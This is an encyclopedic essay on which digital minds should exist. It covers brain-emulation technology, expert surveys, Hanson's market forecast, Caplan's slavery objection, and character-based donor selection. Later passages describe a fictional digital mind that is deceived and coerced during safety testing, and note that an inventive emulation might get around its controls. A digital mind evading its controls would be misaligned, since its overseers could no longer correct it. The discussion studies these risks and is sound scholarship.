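# Selecting digital minds: economic value, care and creativity, and who decides

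## What digital minds are and at which points minds are selected

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, either as a copy of a particular human brain or as an AI system with a mind of its own. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether any digital minds exist today, but people are already interested in which ones should exist, mainly because software is so easy to copy. In a society of digital minds, the population would depend less on births and natural deaths than on decisions about which minds to store, start, duplicate and shut down. Some writers would base those decisions on economic value. Others would choose minds for traits such as care and creativity, and still others would refuse to rank minds and try to keep a wide variety of them.

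### From a brain to running software

An emulation is software that reproduces how one particular human brain works. The economist Robin Hanson, who has forecast an economy in which such minds do most of the work, calls it an "em"; others call it an "upload". Nobody has made one yet, but the proposed procedure is to preserve a brain, scan it, build a model from the scan and run the model.

Technicians first preserve the fine structure of the brain with chemicals, deep cold or both. They then cut the brain into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick, and image them under an electron microscope. This scan destroys the brain. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct the errors to produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Modellers then give every neuron a rule for when it fires and every synapse (the junction between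 two neurons) a strength. A computer runs the model, with a robotic or simulated body to supply sensations and carry out movements. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adds that researchers also need recordings from living brains, because wiring alone doesn't show how the neurons behave.

The same paper distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail. The paper's example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A convincing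 imitation of a person is therefore far from enough for that person to survive as software.

Once a mind is software, its operator can do several things that biology rules out. The operator can copy the mind, and each copy starts with all the memories and skills of the original and diverges only afterwards. The copies descended from one original form a lineage, which Hanson calls a "clan". The operator can also change the speed at which a mind runs. Biological neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while electronic circuits switch billions of times a second, so an emulation on enough parallel hardware might live through a subjective year in a few days. Finally, the operator can save a mind's state and restart it later from that point, or delete it.

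### AI systems, and a condition on the whole argument

AI systems are the other candidates for digital minds. They share all these features of software, but they are not copied from a human, and their makers shape their traits in training. Whether they have minds at all is much more contentious than it would be for a faithful emulation.

For both kinds, the ethical argument assumes that the minds in question are conscious or matter morally for some other reason. The social forecasts don't need that assumption, since unconscious emulations would compete for jobs just as well, but a reader who rejects it will see no victim when someone deletes an emulation. No existing test can settle whether digital minds could be conscious. Participants in an expert survey by Caviola and Saad (2025), *Futures with Digital Minds*, gave the main reasons on each side. In one argument in favour, surgeons replace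 a conscious person's neurons, a few at a time, with artificial parts that do the same job. The person's thinking would carry on unchanged, and it seems implausible that their experience would disappear partway through. Sceptics replied that experience may require living tissue, and that computational functionalism (the view that the right computation is both necessary and sufficient for experience) is probably false.

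### Five points of selection

Selection can happen at five points. First, some brains are stored, but most are not. Second, someone chooses which stored brains to scan. Third, someone decides which scans to run, since a scan is an inert file until then. Fourth, a running mind may be copied many times, a few times or not at all. Fifth, because every copy uses hardware and electricity, someone must continually decide which copies to keep running. For AI systems, decisions about what to train replace the first two points, and the other three stay the same.

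Copying has by far the largest effect on who makes up the population. Suppose that a project scans 1,000 people, runs 999 of them once each and runs the remaining one a million times. The population is then 1,000,999, and the share of the single large lineage is

1,000,000 / 1,000,999 ≈ 99.9%.

Now suppose the project had scanned twice as many people, 2,000, and 1,999 of them each ran as a single copy. The large lineage would still make up 99.8% of the population. If that lineage also ran ten times faster than everyone else in the original example, it would account for 99.99% of all experienced time. Even a fair rule for admission can therefore have almost no effect on the makeup of the population if a different rule governs copying.

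For a person whose brain nobody preserves, preservation is the decision that matters. It is a rescue choice, which settles which existing people survive, whereas a creation choice settles which new minds or further copies come into being. A rescue choice resembles hospital triage, because the candidates already exist and each one passed over loses a future. In a creation choice, the mind left unmade never existed, so it is hard to name anyone who has lost out. Most people would object to a hospital that allotted beds by earning power, but few think that a couple who stop at two children have harmed a third. Some moral theories do count the absence of a happy life as a loss, but their defenders have to argue for that view, whereas a patient's claim to treatment doesn't depend on any special theory.

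The line between rescuing a mind and creating one is less clear for software than for patients. Running a stored scan for the first time looks like completing a rescue, while running a second copy looks like creation. Someone who believes that an emulation is only a replica, and that the person died with the brain, will count even the first run as creation. Once a copy is running, it is an existing mind whatever its origin, and a decision to shut it down raises the same questions as rescue.

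### Economic value and character

The economic criterion for selecting minds ranks them by *w* − *c*, where *w* is what buyers will pay for a year of one copy's work and *c* is the cost of its hardware and power for that year. It favours making more copies as long as the next one brings in more than it costs. A million copies of the same lawyer will probably each earn less than the first did, which limits how far a single lineage can spread on this criterion, though the limit may be very high.

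What a buyer pays for a mind can differ from what the mind is worth to everyone, and arguments for "economic value" often switch between the two meanings. A mathematician whose theorems anyone may use for free receives little of their benefit in wages. A talented fraudster can earn well from an employer who shares the proceeds, while the victims bear the loss. Payments also depend on how much money buyers have, and they leave out what the mind's life is worth to the mind itself. An economist could try to correct *w* for all of this, for instance with taxes and subsidies, but someone would have to estimate the corrections, and the criterion would no longer be simply what the market pays.

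The character criterion selects minds by traits such as care, creativity or honesty, whatever the market pays for them. People confuse two reasons for wanting such traits. One may want caring minds for their effects, because they look after others and keep their promises, or one may value care in itself and think a world with more of it is better even if nothing else changes. Someone who wants care only for its effects would have no objection to a system that nurses patients exactly as well as a devoted nurse does but feels nothing for them, whereas someone who values care in itself would. Anyone can check whether caring minds produce better results, and perhaps find that buyers already pay for them, but such findings have no bearing on whether care is good in itself.

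### How far the technology has come

Human brain emulation is a distant prospect. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly towards brain emulation. Complete synapse-level connectomes exist only for small animals, chiefly the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. In the mouse, the largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample is of similar size, about 0.00007% of a brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

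The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original roundworm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $100, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace than those of a larval fish. Zanichelli and colleagues nevertheless regard mapping as more tractable than recording neural activity, because dead tissue can be mapped slowly. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution, and the team expects physical constraints to keep this out of reach for whole mammalian brains for the foreseeable future. Emulating a person would therefore require a way to infer what neurons do from how they look, which no one has yet developed.

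Public claims about fly emulation have gone further than the science. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected a complete fruit-fly brain emulation, with over 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body, and that it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model was based on work that Philip Shiu and colleagues had published in 2024, and the company had not released the new part, the link to the body. A newer map of a male fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons by Tom's Hardware's count in *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, then prompted many public demonstrations in which virtual flies appeared to play video games. "We have not uploaded flies," the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*.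 He found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. He also described the limits of the 2024 model, which includes the number of synapses between each pair of neurons but derives the strength of each connection from that number and gives every neuron the same threshold and time constant. Such a model can reproduce some simple behaviours, but it can hardly capture what distinguishes one fly from another, and those individual differences are what would matter to a person being emulated.

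Preservation is further along, at least in the laboratory. By 2018 researchers had preserved the synapses of a whole pig brain using a fast chemical fixative followed by very cold storage, as the Brain Preservation Foundation announced in *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain*. Future Timeline (2026) reported on a preprint by Aurelia Song and colleagues, who found that in pigs the process must begin within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest. Within that window, membranes and synapses looked well preserved under the microscope, but the team recovered no activity or memories.

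A case from a German university hospital shows how much worse brain preservation can be after an ordinary death than in a planned experiment. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (German, Grotemeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman in her early fifties with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the motor neurons, who chose assisted suicide and asked the hospital to preserve her brain. She died at home, and the autopsy took place 20 hours later. A small sample still showed synapses, but the surrounding tissue was full of holes. The doctors had told her beforehand that reading out memories or restoring brain function was speculation about the distant future. Her brain is due to go into permanent storage at −150 °C. Methods for cold storage are also improving. *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* (Garrood, Keberle and colleagues, 2026)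 gives a protocol for storing whole fixed brains at low temperature, since some molecules in brains stored in fluid gradually become harder to detect.

All of this assumes that a preserved structure holds the person's memories. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, and 70.5% agreed that long-term memory is maintained mainly by patterns of connection and the strengths of synapses. They did not agree on which physical features are critical, and therefore on what a scan would have to capture. Roundworms provide some direct evidence, because they kept a learned behaviour after researchers froze and revived them. But *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, co-written by one of those researchers, notes that nobody has independently replicated the result. A roundworm also has only about 300 neurons.

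### What experts expected in 2025

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity to fare well or badly. These restrictions are narrower than "a mind that runs on a computer" and presumably lowered some of the estimates.

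| Question | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
| Someone will create one at some point | 73% |
| One exists by 2025 | 4.5% |
| One exists by 2030 | 20% |
| One exists by 2040 | 40% |
| One exists by 2050 | 50% |
| One exists by 2100 | 65% |
| The first is a machine-learning system | 50% |
| The first is a brain simulation | 15% |

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds plausible or important. The difference between groups supports this warning. The median estimate for 2040 was 50.5% among researchers on digital minds and 15% among the professional forecasters, although seven forecasters are too few for a reliable estimate.

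Participants thought a brain simulation more likely than a machine-learning system to be capable of experience in principle (88% against 70%), but they expected machine learning to produce such a mind first because it has the funding and the working systems. If they are right, the first decisions about which digital minds should exist will be about which AI systems to create. Companies will make most of these decisions, since participants expected them to lead production in the first decade.

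Participants also expected the number of digital minds to grow fast. Assuming the first digital mind is a machine-learning system built by 2040, the median participant thought that within five years digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. One reason they gave was that anyone able to run one such mind would probably have the computing power to run many. Some expected this to take much longer, and the mean was 89 years, excluding those who answered "never".

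## The case for selecting by economic value

The most detailed account of what a market would do with digital minds is about emulations. It began with *If Uploads Come First*, in which Hanson (1994) supposed that engineers learn to copy a brain into software before anyone knows how to program a human-level AI. He thought this could happen because copying a brain would take little understanding of how the whole works. In that scenario, human labour would still be valuable, and anyone with the hardware could make more of it. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expanded the idea into a book-length forecast of an emulation society, including its wages, families and politics.

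Hanson writes that he mainly tries to foresee "what will be, rather than what should be", and he leaves his verdict on the world he predicts to a short part near the end. A reader can reject that verdict and still accept his forecast that competition would fill the world with copies of a few hundred people, even if they think this is a terrible way to decide who exists.

### How copying lowers wages

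Hanson's example in the 1994 essay is a contract lawyer who lives as an emulation. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start without the job, spouse and possessions that the original keeps. Hanson assumes the lawyer may agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, even if the copy has to borrow money for its hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

Suppose running her costs $1 an hour, including hardware, power and the loan, and an hour of her work earns $10. Each copy then makes a profit of $9 an hour, so she or an investor will want another. As the copies compete for legal work, the fee falls. At $5 an hour, another copy still makes a profit of $4. Copying remains profitable until the fee falls close to $1.

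How many copies that takes depends on demand. If the fee halves whenever the number of lawyers quadruples, then

fee = $10 / √*n*,

where *n* is the number of lawyers as a multiple of the starting number. The fee reaches $1 at *n* = 100. Clients then spend ten times as much on lawyers as before, but a hundred times as many lawyers share the money. Hanson expects something similar across the whole economy, with total wealth rising while the income of each copy falls.

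Hanson argues that a few willing lawyers are enough for this to happen, provided they are too numerous to fix wages among themselves, because each can supply as many copies as the market will take. Wages then fall to about the lowest that any one capable lawyer will accept, and copies of that lawyer make up a large share of all lawyers. The others can hold out for more, but nobody needs to hire them. In the book, Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to within roughly a factor of four of hardware costs once 1,000 scanned people were competing for jobs and engineers had found 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds. In the example above, that means a wage of no more than about $4.

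He did expect some obstacles. People learn most jobs by working alongside others, which takes time, and the first emulations would lack good bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. A workforce of near-identical minds might also do badly in trades where creativity is valued. He thought the sameness could be an advantage in contract law, because it would help a lineage build a reputation.

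With wages this close to cost, small differences in ability decide which minds run at all. Two lineages might use the same hardware at $1 an hour, with one producing work worth $1.00 an hour and the other $1.03. The more productive lineage can offer up to $1.03 an hour for a machine, which its rival can't match without running at a loss, so it can keep taking machines until it fills the trade. A 3% advantage matters much less among biological humans because they can't be copied. The best surgeon in a city can operate on only so many patients, so other surgeons treat the rest.

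### Why most emulations would descend from a few hundred people

Hanson's *Boost For Being Best* uses order statistics, the probability theory of ranked values in a sample, to estimate how far ahead the best person in the world would be. It assumes that the abilities of 10 billion people are drawn independently from a normal distribution. On average, the best person is then about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, the second is about 0.147 standard deviations below the best, and the third is another 0.075 below the second.

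To turn ability into output he uses the log-normal distribution of wages. On this assumption a person *z* standard deviations above the mean produces exp(σ*z*) times as much as the median person, where σ measures how widely output varies. A σ of about 0.23 reproduces his results:

| Comparison | Gap in standard deviations | Ratio of output |
|---|---|---|
| Best person to median | 6.4 | exp(0.23 × 6.4) ≈ 4.4 |
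| Best to second-best | 0.147 | exp(0.23 × 0.147) ≈ 1.034 |
| Best to third-best | 0.222 | exp(0.23 × 0.222) ≈ 1.052 |

Hanson rounds these figures, making the best person four to five times as productive as the median, over 3% better than the runner-up and 5% better than the third. The figures are sensitive to σ. If σ were 0.46, the best person would be about 19 times as productive as the median and 7% better than the runner-up.

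The factor of four or five explains why nobody would pay to copy a typical worker. The 3% lead limits how much the winning lineage can keep, because if it charged more than that, its customers would switch to the runner-up. Hanson calculates that this lead is worth about 20 extra minutes of leisure in a ten-hour day. He considers this an underestimate, partly because most real abilities have fatter tails than a normal distribution and partly because top lineages could agree not to undercut each other. If the best two set their wages together and competed only with the third, they could take 30 and 10 extra minutes.

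Different people are best at different jobs, so many lineages would survive. In the book, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive lineages, and in an interview on The Jim Rutt Show Hanson spoke of "the few hundred most productive humans". Even 1,000 would be one person in ten million. Training costs favour large lineages, which can train one copy, duplicate it and spread the expense over many workers. Common lineages would also know one another well and discriminate against rare ones.

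The calculation assumes that the market has searched all 10 billion people, which it would not have done at the start. The best of 1,000 people drawn at random is on average only about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly twice as productive as the median. Hanson also recognised in 1994 that being scanned early might matter more than talent. If scanning is expensive, or if the earliest emulations run very fast, the first few dozen people scanned could gain so much experience that billions of their copies fill almost every job.

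### The traits that would spread

Hanson bases much of the list of traits in *The Age of Em* on research into who is productive today. He expects emulations to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, extraverted and emotionally stable, and more often married and religious than people are now. They would work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day and be about as exceptional as today's billionaires or Olympic gold medallists. Most would have a subjective age of fifty or more, because he expects their productivity to peak then. He also expects older minds to be more trusting and less prone to lying and crime. Poverty would shift their culture towards honour, order and hard work and away from leisure and variety.

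Even a weak correlation can matter when selection is this extreme. If a trait has a correlation of 0.2 with productivity and both are normally distributed, people who are 6.4 standard deviations above the mean in productivity will average 0.2 × 6.4 = 1.28 standard deviations above the mean on the trait, which is higher than about 90% of the population. They would still vary on the trait almost as much as ordinary people do. A correlation found among ordinary workers also may not hold for the most productive person in ten billion.

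Other traits would spread because they make a mind willing to be copied. The 1994 essay predicts selection for capable people who accept low wages and "value life even when life is hard". An emulation may be able to make a copy that works on a task for a few hours and then ends. Emulations that regard this as death will turn the work down, so it will go to lineages that think of it as forgetting an afternoon. Most emulations in the book are short-lived copies of this kind, which Hanson calls "spurs". But he expects lineages that multiply just because they like company to lose out eventually to those that invest for the highest long-term return. He also expects few children, since copying a trained adult is much cheaper than raising a child.

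Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* adds that emulations who work more and earn less, however agreeable, would lack the resources that modern elites can spend on altruism. He expects more regulation than Hanson does, and cautions that such arguments should change estimates of an emulation society's values by single percentage points at most.

### From forecast to justification

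Hanson's work provides most of what someone would need to argue that economic value should determine which minds exist, and the case is better than it first sounds.

One attraction of selecting by economic value is that nobody has to judge what a mind is worth. A panel that chose minds on merit would have to agree on what merit is, and its members' prejudices would shape the population. With buyers choosing instead, a hospital can pay for a digital nurse and a studio can pay for a digital composer without needing each other's approval. An unpopular mind survives if enough buyers want its work.

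The buyers may be less varied than this suggests. When a reader of a review by the economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague, asked what all these emulations would be producing, Hanson replied in the comments that a subsistence economy mostly produces the means of subsistence, which for emulations are goods such as computers, energy and cooling. Prices in such an economy would mainly reflect what it takes to run more emulations, along with the tastes of whoever owns the capital.

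The income that minds earn also pays for more lives. A mind that costs $1 an hour and earns $0.50 needs a subsidy of $0.50. Subsidizing two such minds takes $1 an hour that could have bought hardware for minds able to support themselves, and those minds could help pay for others. Hanson thinks an emulation economy might double every month or so and hold billions of emulations, perhaps trillions. He judges that this world does well by a utilitarian measure that counts how many creatures find their lives worth living.

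The count depends on poor lives being good. Hanson's emulations are poor in that their wages barely cover their upkeep, but they need never be hungry, ill or in pain, and they spend their leisure in splendid virtual surroundings. Most remember agreeing to the job they were created to do. Hanson likens a lineage that would rather have many poor copies than one rich copy to parents who choose the expense of children over a life of leisure. He also notes that most humans in history lived at subsistence level. Caplan replied that hearing this about a child's future would make a middle-class parent feel worse, not better.

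Selection makes it hard to judge the emulations' lives by their own testimony. "To most ems, it seems good to be an em," Hanson writes, but a process that multiplies people who like hard lives will produce contented people under almost any conditions they can survive. A utilitarian can still count their contentment, because it would be real, but people outside those lineages couldn't tell from it whether they would want that life.

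Any limit on copying needs someone who can enforce it everywhere. Without a world government or strong treaties, Hanson argues, some country would develop emulation anyway, and people might copy themselves in secret even under a world government. He thinks delay would make matters worse, because computers keep getting cheaper, so the first lineages could multiply faster if emulation arrived later. If politicians must act, he would prefer that they tax copies and compensate those who lose out. People who own shares in firms that lend to emulations might need no compensation, since they could gain more as investors than they lose as workers. He admits in a footnote that, counted per copy, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

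This supports the market only as the least bad option, and it also weakens the case for the tax, because a tax collector has to find the copies too. Evasion does less damage to a tax than to a ban, since a tax still raises money when some people cheat, while a single unlicensed lineage that evades a ban could fill a whole trade. But competition isn't good just because it is hard to stop, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned that competition could eliminate much of what makes life worth living.

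### Would the market pick the most docile people?

Caplan thinks buyers would choose quite different people from the ones in Hanson's forecast. In June 2016 he asked why buyers who could copy anyone wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" humans, workaholics who have little personal life and never complain. He later argued that most people wouldn't see emulations as human, so the law wouldn't protect them. Humans would at first control which brains to copy and what the copies wake up to. Owners could choose docile people, run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives to learn what they can do, and then demand the same from every other copy under threat of torture. In a post on Econlib (2016), he writes that owners would prefer docile slaves because forcing them to obey costs less.

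Much of the forecast depends on this point. Caplan first said that if he was right about docility and slavery, at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong. He lowered this to 80% after checking five random pages. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson went through the same claims and put the figure at 63%, or 31% excluding the disagreements that came from treating emulations as robot-like.

Hanson's main reply is that docile people are not the most productive. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he argued that the few hundred most productive people alive today are the best guide to what emulations would be like, and that threats of pain are not what motivates them. Pain seems to help only with the most routine and physical work. Caplan countered that fear of execution strongly motivated Stalin's nuclear scientists. He also pointed out that free workers would quit if an employer hurt them, so the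 rarity of pain in modern workplaces is poor evidence that pain doesn't work.

In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson then reviewed the economics of slavery. Owners tended to use full control, backed by pain, for work such as rowing galleys or picking cotton. In complex jobs, where motivation mattered more, they more often gave slaves some discretion and let them keep part of their earnings. He also found that personality researchers group docility with traits associated with neuroticism, which lowers productivity, and with agreeableness, which tends to raise it. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the blogger Bradley Hansen (2016) called the review "a bit too quick" and some of its statements simply wrong.

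Low wages would also make slavery less profitable. If a mind costs $1 an hour to run and produces $1.03, its owner gains at most three cents, and supervision that costs more than that wipes out the profit. Human owners would also be very slow supervisors. Peter McCluskey, commenting on the post where Caplan set out his steps, noted that an emulation would live through several subjective years between an owner's daily checks. Hanson pointed out in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so unless someone killed people to scan their brains, the first lineages would come from volunteers who expected decent treatment.

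These replies weaken the prediction of slavery more than the prediction of docility. It is much easier to outlaw owning or torturing a mind than to outlaw a preference for workers who don't mind being told what to do. Hanson himself wrote in 1994 that investors would look for capable people with the most "extreme and pliable values". He allows that emulations might be somewhat more submissive than today's workers, and that full-control slavery might be efficient in some jobs, where an owner could fill a whole sector with copies of one enslaved mind. His optimism therefore depends on the fact that most jobs reward initiative, and if that changed, the economic criterion would favour different minds. Caplan is cheerful about his own forecast only because he doubts that emulations would be conscious. For anyone who thinks they would be, his scenario is a reason to reject the criterion or at least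 limit it by law.

### If AI does the work for less

The argument so far depends on buyers wanting the labour of human minds. Hanson saw in 1994 that they might not. He wrote that having loyal human-level AIs could be like owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, and there would be hardly any point in working. In his book, he assumes that AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability when emulations arrive. He gave one basis for such long timelines on The Jim Rutt Show. He had asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in 20 years, and the median answer was 5 to 10% of the way to human abilities. At that rate, going the whole way would take 200 to 400 years.

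AI has since advanced much faster than that, while human emulation remains remote. In 2026 the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin concluded in *Lena, or the road not taken* that there is unlikely ever to be economic demand for the abilities of simulated human brains, which would make digital slavery obsolete before it began. His title refers to a 2021 short story by Sam Hughes, in which people run millions of copies of the first man to have his brain scanned, and uploads do jobs such as driving vehicles and translating. Belkin observes that AI systems already match or exceed the fictional uploads at many of these tasks. Human brains evolved for survival, and he thinks using a simulated one to write computer code makes no more sense than using it to do long division.

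Suppose an emulation still costs $1 an hour to run, as in the earlier example, but an AI system can do an hour of a median person's work for $0.10. Competition would push the price of that work down to about $0.10, so a median emulation would lose about $0.90 an hour. An emulation of the best person out of 10 billion, who is four to five times as productive, would earn $0.40 to $0.50 an hour. That is at most half its running cost, so the economic criterion would select no human minds.

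Economists often answer fears of this kind with comparative advantage. A worker who is worse at everything can still find employment, because the better worker's time is limited. This would not help emulations much if they ran on hardware that could also run AI. The owner of a computer can stop running an emulation and run an AI system instead, which is not possible with a biological brain. Copying also has the same effect on wages whether emulations or AI systems do the work. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains that AI that can fully replace human labour, and that multiplies as fast as factories make hardware, would push wages down unless growth in capital or technology made up for it.

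Jim Rutt had put a similar objection to Hanson in the interview. He said that human short-term memory holds about seven items, and that an AI with room for 100 would see connections no human could. Hanson answered that if emulations are best at a substantial fraction of tasks, his forecast holds for those tasks, and other software does the rest. To rule this out, a critic has to show that brain-like software is worse than other software at every task and that nobody can improve it enough to compete. Belkin's examples cover only some kinds of work, so they don't show this, but they do make it much less safe to assume that emulations would find enough jobs to support a large population.

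People might still run as emulations if someone paid for reasons other than their work. Hanson told Rutt that the prospect of immortality could attract investment by itself, and a slow mind would be cheap to run. He expects running costs to be roughly proportional to speed, so an emulation that costs $1 an hour at human speed would cost a tenth of a cent an hour at a thousandth of that speed. Which humans continued as software would then depend on their savings or their relatives' generosity. Buyers of labour would choose among AI systems rather than emulations, and if any of those systems have minds, economic value would still determine how many copies of each exist.

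## The case for selecting by care, creativity and character

Buyers of labour will run a caring or creative mind only while its work pays for its upkeep, and cheap AI could mean that a human mind's work rarely does. Anyone who wants such minds to exist even when they don't pay for themselves needs another way to choose them. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) make the most explicit proposal for how to choose in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, which considers whose brain should be emulated first. Because they expect emulations to become far more intelligent than any human, they liken the choice to "deciding what sort of god we would like to have for ourselves".

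### Choosing the first person to emulate

Feygin and colleagues want a donor who is compassionate and charitable, thinks well of humanity, understands their own and other people's feelings, and has long been content with life. For values, they use a list from psychology that sorts what people care about into ten types. Their ideal donor cares more about benevolence (the welfare of people one knows) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) than about power and tradition.

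In the proposal, the quality closest to creativity is a kind of intelligence, the ability to find problems. Following the psychologist Howard Gardner, the paper distinguishes this ability, which a scientist might use to come up with a new theory, from the ability to solve problems. It favours problem finders because programs can already solve many problems, whereas the ability to find them would be very difficult to code. It is sensible not to give scarce places to people for an ability that software can supply, but this reasoning makes the case for creative people depend on the current limits of software, which change over time.

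Candidates must be between 21 and 65, an upper limit that already applies to airline pilots. The proposal excludes people with serious brain injuries, dementia, convictions for violent crimes, or certain psychiatric diagnoses, including schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and antisocial, narcissistic and borderline personality disorders. Members of the research team and their relatives are also ineligible, because they might feel pressure to volunteer and the team couldn't judge them objectively. The Human Genome Project barred laboratory staff from donating DNA for similar reasons.

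The psychiatric exclusions cover very different conditions. Antisocial personality disorder is defined partly by disregard for other people, so the diagnosis bears directly on whether someone would be safe with power. Schizophrenia has no such link to malice. A better argument for excluding people who have it is that every copy would have the illness, so a million copies might mean a million people in distress, with no tested treatment for a mind made of software.

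The rules could also exclude some creative people. If bipolar disorder is more common among unusually original people, excluding everyone who has it would remove some of the problem finders the project is meant to select. So would the stated wish to eliminate anyone who "deviates significantly from normal behavior patterns". The loss might be tiny when choosing one person from billions, but the same rules could noticeably narrow the range of minds if they governed thousands of places.

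Selection would have three stages. The project would advertise as widely as possible, collect basic information and a short essay from each applicant, and reject those who are clearly ineligible. The rest would then complete long questionnaires on their personality, values and intelligence, which Feygin and colleagues would make slightly tedious so that half-hearted applicants drop out. Finally, a small group would live with the researchers for as long as the project could afford. The team would watch how the applicants treat one another, teach them useful skills and give them time to change their minds.

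Questionnaires measure character badly even when people answer honestly. Suppose scores correlate at 0.5 with how caring people really are. The top scorer among 1,000 applicants would score about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, but would on average be only 1.6 above it in actual care. About 55 of the 1,000 applicants would be at least that caring.

Applicants can also fake these qualities, and the prize, which the paper describes as a form of immortality, gives them a strong motive to do so. The live-in stage is meant to expose anyone who has only written a good application. How much it helps depends on how well pretenders can keep up the act. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants would abuse the power of being an emulation, and there is room for only 40 of the other 80 among the finalists. If the team catches 19 of the 20, one remains among 41 finalists, and a random choice from these has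 a 2.4% chance of picking the abuser. If the abusers pretend well enough that the team catches only ten, the other ten remain among 50 finalists, and the risk is 20%, the same as choosing at random from all 100 applicants.

If the project picks ten of the 41 finalists, there is a 24% chance that the abuser is among them, but the other nine can keep watch. Feygin and colleagues prefer to start with a team, partly to reduce the danger from a single emulation that goes wrong. But observing candidates beforehand cannot show how a kind person will behave once they have no body and can copy themselves. Feygin and colleagues also expect experience to keep shaping an emulation after it starts, and they worry that a mind that never dies may eventually turn malicious.

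### Safety, usefulness and the traits themselves

The paper treats good character mainly as a qualification for a job. The authors think the first emulation's most important task would be to develop safeguards for humanity, so they prefer people with experience in AI research, ideally a team of AI safety researchers. They would also look for whatever skills suit the emulation's intended use. A kind retired bus driver could therefore pass every test of character and still lose to a kind computer scientist. The preference for safety researchers is in tension with the ban on the project's own staff, since the people who best understand the dangers of emulation may well be working on it.

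People who value good character for its effects may want safety or benefits to others, and these aims favour different candidates. A timid man who never helps anyone might be perfectly safe. Creativity can make a candidate less safe, because an inventive mind is more likely to find a way around its controls. A cold but brilliant vaccine researcher might do more for others than a warm person of average ability. Someone who values care and creativity for their own sake might still choose the warm person, or a composer whose music nobody else will ever hear.

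The safety argument is strongest if emulations become powerful before anyone knows how to control them, because the donor's good will may then be the only protection. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about competition among emulations, also advises choosing benevolent people early on. If reliable controls existed, a project could give less weight to character and more to talent.

Changing a mind after it starts running would be another way to make it safe. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, show what this might involve with Emma, a fictional digital mind that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company deceives Emma about where she is and tests whether she would harm people. Whenever she chooses badly, it erases her memory and adjusts her mind. It also makes her feel stress or fear whenever she has an unwanted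 thought, until she stops having it. She spends about ten million subjective years in this stage of testing before her first limited release.

Bradley and Saad identify ten ways the process plausibly wrongs her. Their argument gives a safety-minded project a moral reason to look for people who already have good values, since it would then have less need to force values on anyone. But it would still want to test its emulations, and some tests could involve the same deception.

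### An argument from choosing children

The most developed theory of choosing who comes into existence is about children. In 2001 the philosopher Julian Savulescu argued that parents who can choose among possible children, for example by testing embryos, should select the one with the best chance of the best life. He called this principle procreative beneficence. *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance* (Savulescu and Kahane, 2009) later restated it as a "significant moral reason" to select the child likely to enjoy the most well-being.

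Suppose a couple has two embryos, and one carries a gene for a painful disease. Many people would see a reason to choose the other, even though the child with the disease couldn't complain about being chosen, because otherwise that child would never have existed. This is the non-identity problem, in which a choice can seem wrong even though it makes nobody worse off. Savulescu's principle explains the intuition by comparing the lives that might result, so it doesn't require a victim.

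Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, objects that Savulescu confuses reasons with obligations. Parents may have some reason to want the best for their children without having a duty to produce the best child they can. He notes that even very good parents don't do everything that would be best for their children. He also doubts that anyone can plausibly say what the best human life is. *Why We Are Not Morally Required to Select the Best Children* (2008) also rejects the duty. Claiming that parents have a significant reason, rather than a duty, answers part of Sparrow's objection but doesn't settle what makes a life best. That question would be even harder for emulations, whose lives could differ from any that people have known.

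Procreative beneficence also only partly supports selecting for character, because it concerns how well the chosen child's own life will go. It fits the wish for a donor who is content, but it would favour a caring donor only if caring people have better lives. Some philosophers have argued that Savulescu and Kahane's reasoning supports choosing the child who would add most value to the world. That broader principle would support selecting for care and creativity, but it would also allow parents to choose a child for being useful to others.

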